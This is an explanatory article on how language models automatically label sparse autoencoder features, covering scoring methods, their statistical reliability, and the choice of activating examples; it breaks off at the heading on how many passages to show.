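# Design choices in automated feature labelling with language models

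## How an automated labelling pipeline works

In automated feature labelling, one language model writes short plain-English descriptions of the internal units of another. The method comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers adopted it because current tools extract millions of units from a single model, and a person can carefully examine only a few hundred.

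A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called the activation vector. Each entry in the list is a neuron. Neurons are poor units to label because most are "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron is active in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this hypothesis, a network represents far more features than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping directions of the same space. A direction is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. A feature is a direction (or a single neuron, for those who still label neurons) whose activation researchers can measure on every token.

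### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance which directions matter. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to copy activation vectors from its input to its output while using very few of its hidden units at a time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

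Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token, with $n$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W_{enc}$, adds a constant vector $b_{enc}$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. What comes out, $f(x)$, has $M$ entries, one per feature, and entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the original. Each feature owns one column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$, its decoder direction, and the rebuilt vector is the weighted sum

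$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the count gets. Designs differ in how they set features to zero. *Gemma Scope* uses a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature, and "TopK" SAEs keep only the K largest entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the idea, set negative values to zero and penalised the total activation instead of the count.

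In these formulas, $M$ does not depend on $n$. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of features, and superposition is a reason to choose a large one. A common width in *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models, is $2^{17}$, or 131,072 features. For the 9-billion-parameter model, that is about 37 times the length of the activation vector. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of this width at three places in each of that model's 42 layers: the attention output, the output of the feed-forward (MLP) block, and the residual stream, which is the running total passed from layer to layer. That gives 42 × 3 × 131,072, or about 16.5 million, features for one model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with up to about 262,000 features on every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models. With three SAEs of that width per layer,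 a 42-layer model would have about 33 million features.

A single SAE can have tens of millions of features. *Llama Scope* (2024) lists one with 16 million for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of these features probably overlap, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge about their own 30 million, so there are probably fewer distinct concepts than features. But training gives each feature only an index number and a vector, so a person or a program has to supply its meaning.

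### From corpus to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built delphi, an open-source pipeline for labelling features automatically, and described it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). Its stages are typical, and one feature from the paper is enough to illustrate them.

The software first runs the subject model, whose features need labels, over a large body of text and records the activation of every feature on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, split into stretches of 256 tokens. Nearly all of the recorded activations are zero. In the SAEs they studied, which had 131,072 features each, between 30 and 66 features were active on an average token, depending on the layer. At 50 active features per token, the average feature is active on about 4 tokens in 10,000, or about 3,800 times in the corpus. But 30% of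 the features were active 200 times or fewer, and 15% were never active. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. The choice of text therefore determines which features can get a label.

For each feature, the software then picks activating examples, which are passages on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 40, each 32 tokens long. For the feature in question, they include "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The feature stays at zero on many other passages in the same corpus, including some about frozen pizzas and kindergarten classes.

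The software then assembles a prompt. It prints each passage in full, puts double angle brackets around the active tokens, and lists those tokens again after the passage with their activation strengths. The prompt instructs the explainer, the model that writes the label, to describe concisely what the examples have in common. The explainer must not mention the brackets and should avoid listing alternatives. Its last line must follow a fixed format so that a program can extract the label. The prompt also includes a few worked examples of good answers. In one of them, the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon", and the answer is a label about common idioms with a positive sentiment.

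Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the explainer, in a setup they priced at $200 per million features. For the example feature, the model produced a label about prepositions and verbs that denote "directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift" in position, state or context. The label is sensible but broader than the evidence, since it covers any sort of movement and every activating passage in the paper's illustration is about going back.

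Finally, a scorer tests the label on passages that the explainer did not see. The scorer is also a language model, often the same one, and it receives only the label and the passages. In the example it got five: "We needed to go back-to", a remark on the term "regression", something about game species that "were driven", a baritone's name, and "except for students entering". It returned 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, meaning that it expected the feature to be active on the first three. The last 0 slightly favours the label, because entering is directional movement and a more literal scorer might have answered 1. A score therefore depends on how the scorer interprets the label as well as on the label's wording.

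### The scores

The five-passage test above is **detection**. The scorer sees whole passages, some activating and some not, and sorts them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the usual summary statistic, balanced accuracy:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right).$$

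Suppose the scorer is given 50 activating and 20 inactive passages for the return feature. This is the mix used in an earlier write-up of the same pipeline, published in July 2024 by EleutherAI, the research group that developed it. If the scorer accepts 40 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 3 of the 20 (the 40 and 3 are invented), the detection score is ½(40/50 + 17/20) = ½(0.80 + 0.85) = 0.825. A scorer that accepted every passage would be right on 50 of 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as chance.

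A label can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it includes passages where the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses half of the real cases. The choice of inactive passages affects which error the score catches. Random negatives, which are drawn from the corpus at random, seldom contain "stop", so the broad label is easier to catch with close negatives, which resemble the activating examples and will contain the word.

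**Fuzzing** tests a label on tokens rather than whole passages. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In EleutherAI's version, most passages have the true marks, and the rest have the same typical number of marks on tokens where the feature is inactive. Other versions put the false marks in passages where the feature is never active. The statistic is again balanced accuracy. Detection and fuzzing scores can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label identified the right kind of word but gave the scorer almost no help in recognising passages where the feature was active.

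**Simulation** asks for more. The scorer predicts an activation $\hat a_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the Pearson correlation with the true activations $a_t$, pooled over all tokens of all the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so the simulating model only has to get the relative strengths right, which is still hard. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline labelled one feature as web addresses with query parameters. The feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating model had to work out which parts of each address were active.

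**Embedding** scoring needs no model to answer questions. A small encoder turns the label $z$ and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them, $s(z,x)$, ranks the passages. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked activating passage $x^+$ ranks above a randomly picked inactive one $x^-$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(z,x^+) > s(z,x^-)\big).$$

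**Surprisal** scoring uses the same statistic but ranks passages by $\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z)$, where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives passage $x$, $z$ is the label being scored, and $\tilde z$ is a filler label, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make activating passages easier to predict.

**Generative** scoring turns the test around. A language model writes $K$ new texts to fit the label, the subject model processes them, and the score (generative accuracy) is the share on which the feature is active:

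$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{feature active somewhere in text } k\big].$$

EleutherAI used ten generated texts per label, so a label scores 0.7 if seven of them activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an earlier method, SASC, which reports how many standard deviations higher the average activation is on such texts than on unrelated ones. Scoring with generated texts doesn't detect labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to both "don't stop" and "won't stop", a label that mentions only "don't stop" can still get full marks, because the model may use that phrase in all ten sentences.

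All of these tests concern the text that sets a feature off. Two others concern what the feature does to the subject model's output. In **intervention** scoring, researchers boost the feature while the subject model writes, and measure how much more probable the label becomes to a scorer that reads the result:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with the boost})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text without it})\big].$$

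Ablation scoring replaces a neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's predictions change. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and a score of 0 means they change as much as they would if the neuron's average activation were used instead.

The same score name can refer to different quantities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) computes detection and fuzzing as areas under the curve, so its 0.7 is not equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.7. It also uses a score called **purity**, for which a scorer grades natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for how well they match the label. Purity is computed as average precision, and it is high when the strongest activations fall on the matching passages. The paper's main finding is that the corpus and random variation affect such scores more than the SAE's design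 does, which is a reason to treat small differences with suspicion.

### Where the method came from

The explain-then-score loop goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues), which OpenAI published in May 2023. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and simulation was the main scoring method. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that most activated each neuron to write its label.

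OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons, with mostly poor results. It reported that just over 1,000 neurons had a label scoring 0.8 or more, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. In a side experiment on layer 10, where neuron labels scored 0.147 on average, the team searched for directions that would be easy to explain, and the labels for those directions averaged 0.718. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the search optimised the same score that the team reported. Still, the result suggested that neurons were the wrong thing to label.

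Researchers soon applied the same loop to SAE features, whose directions had not been tuned to the score, and these still scored higher than neurons. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for features of the larger SAE, against 0.59 for neurons (counting only the 32 most active on each token) and 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features with their labels and scores, runs a variant of their code.

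The loop itself has barely changed since 2023. What differs from one pipeline to the next is a handful of settings, for which Paulo and colleagues' main setup is a convenient baseline:

- Which activating examples the explainer gets, and how many. Theirs got 40, from across the range of activation strengths.
- Whether it also gets passages where the feature is inactive. Theirs got none.
- How the prompt marks the active tokens, and what else it contains. They used brackets plus a list of strengths.
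- Whether the explainer reasons in writing before it commits to a label. They tried this and left it out.
- How large the explainer is. Theirs had 70 billion parameters.
- Whether the explainer is a general-purpose model with a good prompt, as theirs was, or one that researchers have fine-tuned for the job, possibly to read the feature's vector directly instead of passages of text.

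## What the scores can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on these settings comes from two test beds. They differ in the units being labelled, the score, and the passages used to compute it, so the same change to a pipeline can score well on one and badly on the other.

### Two test beds

Paulo and colleagues ran their comparisons on more than 500 features of the 131,072-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Their usual explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, also scored the labels. For each label, it judged 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating passages, in shuffled batches of five. To cover the whole range of activation strengths, the software sorted the activating passages from weakest to strongest, divided them into ten equal parts and took ten passages from each. The team changed one setting at a time and compared median fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

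The default set-up has median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.67 on embedding. Randomly assigned labels score 0.51 on all three, so a sensible baseline is about 0.5, not 0. A gain of 0.02 in fuzzing is 8% of the default's 0.25 margin over random labels.

Transluce, a research lab, built the other test bed. It released labels for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared explainers on about 2,000 of those neurons. The paper scored the labels by simulation, mostly on passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Researchers often choose passages this way for simulation because it takes a lot of compute and a random passage seldom contains any activation to predict.

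Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can do well on Transluce's test even if it fits only the strongest activations. Such a label loses points on EleutherAI's test, where nine in ten activating passages come from below the top decile. However, EleutherAI's scores don't reflect how strongly a feature responds, because the scorer answers only yes or no. Paulo and colleagues defend this by arguing that SAE features are active so rarely that a yes-or-no prediction could capture most of their variation. The argument is weaker for neurons, which are active far more often.

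### How large a difference has to be

Many of the gaps between settings in these comparisons are 0.01 or 0.02, so it matters how far a median moves by chance. On fuzzing, the middle half of the features in the default set-up score between 0.67 and 0.86. In a roughly bell-shaped distribution that range spans 1.35 standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation $\sigma$ about 0.14. The standard error of a median over $n$ features is then

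$$SE \approx \frac{1.25\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.25 \times 0.14}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.008.$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent medians is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, or 0.011. Two random sets of 500 features would therefore often differ by 0.01 even with the same pipeline. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of at least about 0.022, or two standard errors. Detection and embedding scores are more spread out, so their threshold is about 0.025. Some comparisons in the paper, including the one with human-written labels, cover only 100 features, which raises the threshold to 0.04 or 0.05. Small differences of this kind occur in the paper itself, where what appears to be the same default set-up has a median embedding score of 0.67 in some comparisons and 0.68 in others.

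This calculation treats the two settings as if each had its own features. A paired comparison would do better. It takes the same features under both settings, subtracts one score from the other feature by feature, and averages the differences. Whatever makes a feature easy or hard to label then largely cancels out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a feature's two scores, the standard error of the average difference is

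$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a fuzzing difference of about 0.012 would be distinguishable from chance, and with $\rho = 0.8$, about 0.008 would be. So some of the small effects may well be real. But the published medians and quartiles do not determine $\rho$, and the difference for each feature cannot be calculated without the individual scores. A shift of 0.01 in fuzzing, detection and embedding together is slightly better evidence than a shift in one alone, but not three times better, because the three scores test the same labels on the same features.

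A single label's score is much noisier than a median score. If a label sorts 76% of 200 test passages correctly, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.24/200} \approx 0.03$. Two labels for the same feature, tested on separate sets of passages, would need scores about 0.08 apart to give good evidence that one was better.

### Stable averages and unstable labels

How much a feature's score depends on accidents of the pipeline is something van der Ben and colleagues measured directly. They labelled about 250 features from each of two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and then varied one thing at a time:

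- the sample: five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most;
- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (also general web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. For each variation they computed the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

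$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among scores of the same feature under different conditions. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps the same score under all conditions. An ICC of 0 means that knowing which feature a score belongs to does not help predict the score. Statisticians usually call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. Estimates slightly below zero are possible and, for practical purposes, count as zero. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

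| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label makes little difference to its simulation or detection score, but Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and its own phrasing may have been easy for it to interpret. Detection scores also remain similar when the explainer changes. If the same held in EleutherAI's test bed, a paired comparison of two explainers there could detect differences in detection score of about 0.01. However, drawing new passages removes most of the information in the scores about which feature is which.

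Changing the corpus reduces agreement between scores nearly as much, but this may not be a problem, because a feature that responds to legal prose can deserve a different score on computer code. That doesn't explain why van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between scores on the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

The instability matters most to anyone who selects the best-scoring features. On detection, two top-ten lists from different samples had about twice the overlap expected by chance on Pythia and no more than chance on Apertus. In a pool of this size, both results amount to less than one shared feature out of ten. After a paraphrase, about nine of the top ten features remained on the list.

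Gemini Flash described one Pythia feature as algebraic equations in all five samples, in nearly the same words each time. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, the noise in the simulation score must come from the test passages.

Average scores can stay steady even when individual features change rank, because independent errors cancel. Van der Ben and colleagues tested detection on ten activating and ten inactive passages per feature. For a label that is right 76% of the time, 20 passages give a standard error of about 0.10, which is large enough to reorder the features. Averaging over 250 features reduces the error to about 0.006. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five samples, even though the ranking of individual features kept changing.

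Averaging over features cancels only the errors that differ from feature to feature. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one sample to 0.52 in another, although chance should have moved them by only about 0.02. The five samples also ranked in the same order on Apertus, a different model, with nearly the same averages. Something common to every feature in a sample, perhaps the way the software assembled the test, must have shifted the scores together. This version of simulation was also coarser than the usual one, since the prompt asked for one number per passage instead of one per token. The near-zero ICCs for simulation are therefore weak evidence about Transluce's scores.

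Their conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable under every variation also deserves less weight. Average fuzzing scores in the study were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, while Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. If nearly all features score about the same, there is almost no between-feature variance for an ICC to measure. The study is good evidence against ranking features on 20 passages each, but weaker evidence against comparing averages over 500 features with 200 passages each, which is what most of the ablations do.

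Related benchmarks have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used suite for comparing SAEs. Two metrics failed several checks. The others varied more between random seeds and were worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed.

### Agreement with other scores and with people

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. One way to check a score is to see whether it agrees with others. Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 labels. Separately, they asked people to rate 81 labels against a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. The table gives the rank correlations.

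| | Simulation | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores depend on which tokens are active, and they agree with each other. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores depend on which passages are active, and they form another cluster. One feature's label in the study mentioned logical operators and conjunctions. It scored 0.73 on simulation, where the simulating model correctly predicted activity on the word "plus", but only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions. Another label, about verbs and prepositions of movement, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04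 on simulation. The embedding model matched the label to passages about motion, but the simulating model predicted activity on the wrong words in them.

A design choice that helps an explainer name the right tokens can raise some scores without changing others. Part of the disagreement between scores also comes from weak scoring models. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulating model raised the simulation score's correlation with every other score. Its correlation with the detection score, for example, rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

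Human ratings agree best with fuzzing, then simulation, then detection. But with only 81 labels, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.69 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.79, so their order is uncertain. The gap between these three and embedding and surprisal, which take less compute, is more convincing. The top grade on the human scale also refers to active tokens, which may have favoured fuzzing. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variation in human rankings unexplained. A higher fuzzing score is therefore a reasonable sign that people would prefer one set of labels to another, but it doesn't reliably predict which individual labels they would prefer.

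The choice of scorer affects scores overall. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers, Llama 3.1 70B had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while Llama 3.1 8B had 0.70 on both. The 0.06 drop in fuzzing is larger than many effects of pipeline design, so scores from different scorers aren't comparable. However, the 8B model's fuzzing and detection figures, including the quartiles, are identical to those the paper gives for the 8B model as the *explainer*. The paper may have reported the results of one experiment for both, in which case the size of the scorer effect is less certain.

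Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median scores for the same labels were 0.76 and 0.72, close to Llama 3.1 70B's. This is weak evidence that Llama does not favour its own labels in EleutherAI's test bed, where it scores labels it wrote. If it favoured labels in its own style, an outside scorer's results should have been noticeably lower. Simulation is more demanding, and Claude made better use of the labels there, with a median of 0.33 against Llama's 0.29.

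### Bad features and bad labels

All these scores test a feature and its label together. A high score shows that someone who reads the label can predict when the feature is active, but not that the SAE has found a unit the subject model uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with some of their parts held at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction started at random, and its cosine similarity to that starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8 during training. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features per SAE from up to 15 strongly activating passages each, and a separate instance then used each label to sort 50 activating and 50 random passages. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

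The decoder directions in this result were only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where training is free to choose $u$ from all the directions at right angles to $r$. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, while two random directions in a space of this size (2,304 dimensions) typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and the score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. In EleutherAI's test bed, features of an untrained SAE got medians of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than random labels. The scores do detect randomness in when a feature is active, but they barely detect errors in the decoder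 direction, which determines what the feature adds to the subject model's activity.

Low scores are ambiguous too. The explainer may have missed a clear pattern, or there may be no pattern to find. The pattern may also be in something the test does not measure, such as the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6.

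*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests features separately from their labels by leaving the labels out. A judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Over 105 features of a small model, the two researchers averaged 64% as judges, and their results for individual features correlated at 0.83 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No label-based score agreed as closely with human ratings, but here the people and the model were doing the same task, which makes agreement easier. About one feature in seven scored below 30%, and an explainer working from the same passages is unlikely to write a good label for those features.

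Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to name the cause of each failure. DECODE is an interactive tool in which an expert examines a feature's passages beside three labels, each from a different explainer and each with three scores. The expert then puts the feature in one of five categories: the labels explain it well, they miss a pattern in the wording, they miss a pattern in the context, the feature is noisy (its passages share no pattern), or it is half of an arbitrary split. In one split from the study, one feature was active on "station", "static" and other words that begin with "sta", except "state", and another was active only on "state". Each had a reasonable label, and the defect appeared only when an expert compared the two.

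Three experts each sorted 85 to 106 features of a Gemma 2 9B SAE into five categories by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to all 16,384 features. One of the researchers then worked through 233 features more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, to check the results. These were measured by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each category and averages across the categories. A rule that used only scores and the tool's default cut-offs reached 0.36. Its worst fault was passing 58% of the noisy features as well explained. A single expert with the classifier did only slightly better, at 0.37 to 0.41, and all three experts pooled reached 0.62. Most of the weakness was in the classifier, since the experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 while the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29.

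In the experts' full tallies, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, 43% to 46% were noisy, and only 5% to 9% had labels that missed a pattern. These percentages are rough because the classifier made most of the assignments. If they are even approximately right, better prompts and larger explainers can fix the labels of only a small minority of the features in an SAE like this one. A median score over all the features will therefore understate how much a change of explainer helps that minority.

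## Which activating examples to show, and how many

The average feature in the SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied is active about 3,800 times in their corpus, but the explainer's prompt contains only 40 passages. The label therefore depends heavily on how the software picks those 40.

### Three selection rules

Under all three common rules, the software first cuts the corpus into short passages, keeps those in which the feature is active on at least one token, and records the highest activation in each.

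Top sampling ranks the passages by that number and takes the first 40. How extreme these are depends on how many passages there were to rank. If a feature has 3,800 activating passages, the top 40 are the strongest 1%. If it has 200, they are the strongest 20%, and if it has 40, they are all of them. As the corpus grows, top sampling selects a smaller share of the feature's activating passages, although the feature hasn't changed. Van der Ben and colleagues took the ten strongest passages from corpora of only 320,000 tokens. On the Pile, 45% of the active Pythia features had fewer than ten activating passages, so top sampling returned every passage they had.

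Random sampling gives every activating passage the same chance of being chosen, however weak its activation. Banded sampling, which most papers call stratified or quantile sampling, ranks the passages by activation strength, divides the list into equal parts, and draws the same number from each. For example, a sample of 40 passages from ten bands would include four from each band.

Random sampling often selects a similar mix of passages to banded sampling. Each tenth of the ranking contains a tenth of the passages, so 40 random draws also take four from each band on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 1.9$. The chance that they miss the top band is $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, but it rises to 12% with 20 draws and 35% with ten. Banding is therefore a useful precaution when the prompt is short, but should make little difference with 40 passages. The two methods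 differ more if the bands are equal slices of the activation scale instead of equal groups of passages. Most activations are usually weak, so equal slices give strong passages a much larger share of the sample than they have in the data.

### The buffer feature and the food feature

Two features from Paulo and colleagues show what is at stake in the choice between strong passages and a broad sample.

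The explainer wrote one label for the first feature from the passages that activated it most strongly, and another from random passages. The first label described buffers as things that separate or protect, in physical, chemical or digital settings. The second covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The feature seems to respond to the letters "buff", most strongly when they are part of "buffer". Neither label includes this pattern, but the second lists the other words, and it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first.

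We can roughly estimate how much the narrower label missed from the detection score, which averages the scorer's accuracy on activating and on inactive passages. With such a specific label, the scorer probably rejected nearly all the inactive passages. If so, a score of 0.74 means it accepted only about half of the activating ones.

Broad sampling failed on the second feature. When shown the strongest passages, the explainer wrote a label about eating, serving, storing and enjoying food, including leftovers. When shown random passages, it wrote about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, only slightly better than a label assigned at random, while the food label scored 0.89 on both.

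A detection score of 0.89 requires the scorer to have accepted at least 78% of the activating passages, even if it rejected every inactive one. The activating passages cover all ten bands of strength equally, so most of the weaker ones were recognisably about food too. This suggests that the explainer missed a pattern that was present in the random sample, rather than being misled by noise in the weaker activations. It may have missed the pattern because the marked tokens were often grammatical words, and a more capable explainer might have found it.

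### Results over 500 features

In the full comparison, the three rules had these median scores:

| Rule | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Banded | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On fuzzing, both broad rules beat top sampling by more than 0.022. Chance could easily produce a gap up to that size, so the 0.01 difference between the two broad rules may be noise. Top sampling also did worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues warn that banded sampling in particular can make labels too broad, but the arithmetic already implied that the two broad rules would score about the same, and the overly broad label that Paulo and colleagues give as an example, for the food feature, came from random passages.

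The averages combine two opposite effects, which become visible when the test passages are split by strength. Labels from top sampling are better at rejecting text on which the feature is inactive. They are worse at recognising text on which it is weakly active. Accuracy falls towards the weak end under all three rules, but it falls furthest under top sampling. If $a_d$ is the share of activating passages in band $d$ that the scorer accepts, and $r$ is the share of inactive passages it rejects, then

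$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10} a_d + r\right).$$

Suppose a narrow label's acceptance rate falls evenly from 0.95 in the strongest band to 0.35 in the weakest, and its rejection rate on inactive passages is 0.95. Its score is ½(0.65 + 0.95) = 0.80. A broader label's acceptance rate falls only from 0.90 to 0.70, but its rejection rate is 0.88, so it scores ½(0.80 + 0.88) = 0.84. If the test used only the strongest band, the narrow label would score higher, at 0.95 against 0.89. These figures are invented, but tests like Transluce's risk the same reversal because they use mostly the strongest passages.

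EleutherAI's test is biased the opposite way, towards broad sampling, because its test passages have the same mix of activation strengths as a banded prompt. In its earlier experiments on GPT-2, EleutherAI also found that labels written from the strongest passages were too narrow, and that labels written from the whole range worked better on weak passages. It said that matching the distribution of strengths in the prompt to that in the test should raise scores.

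Whether weak activations should count as much as strong ones depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to know whenever a feature is active needs a label that covers the weak cases. But a feature adds its activation times its decoder direction to the SAE's output, so a strong activation changes the output more than a weak one. The strong cases may be the better guide for someone who plans to boost the feature and see what the subject model writes.

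Embedding scores instead favour top sampling over random sampling by 0.04, which is also more than chance would explain. One likely reason is that embedding scoring ranks passages instead of accepting or rejecting them. A scorer that has to accept or reject may reject a passage about kitchen shelves for a label about leftovers, but embedding scoring will still rank that passage above a random one about tax law. Missing weak activations therefore lowers a narrow label's score less. The embedding model also matches topics better than grammar, and the food example suggests that broad samples can push the explainer from topics towards grammar. The fuzzing result deserves more weight because human ratings agreed much better with fuzzing than with embedding, but the reversal shows that broad sampling has a drawback.

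Some recent pipelines mix the rules. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a prompt with up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the activation range, so at least half of a full set of 30 comes from the strongest quarter. Kim and colleagues use 20 passages, five from each of four bands. Mixing is a sensible precaution, since strong passages would have helped with the food feature and weak ones with the buffer feature, but there is little evidence for it. Paulo and colleagues compared only the three pure rules. EleutherAI tried a mixture on GPT-2, with 20 passages from the top 200 and 20 from the full range, but did not single it out as better than random sampling.

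A pipeline could also write one label under each rule and keep the one that scores higher. For the two example features, the labels' detection scores differed by 0.19 and 0.35, well above the gap of about 0.08 needed to tell two labels for the same feature apart.

### How many passages

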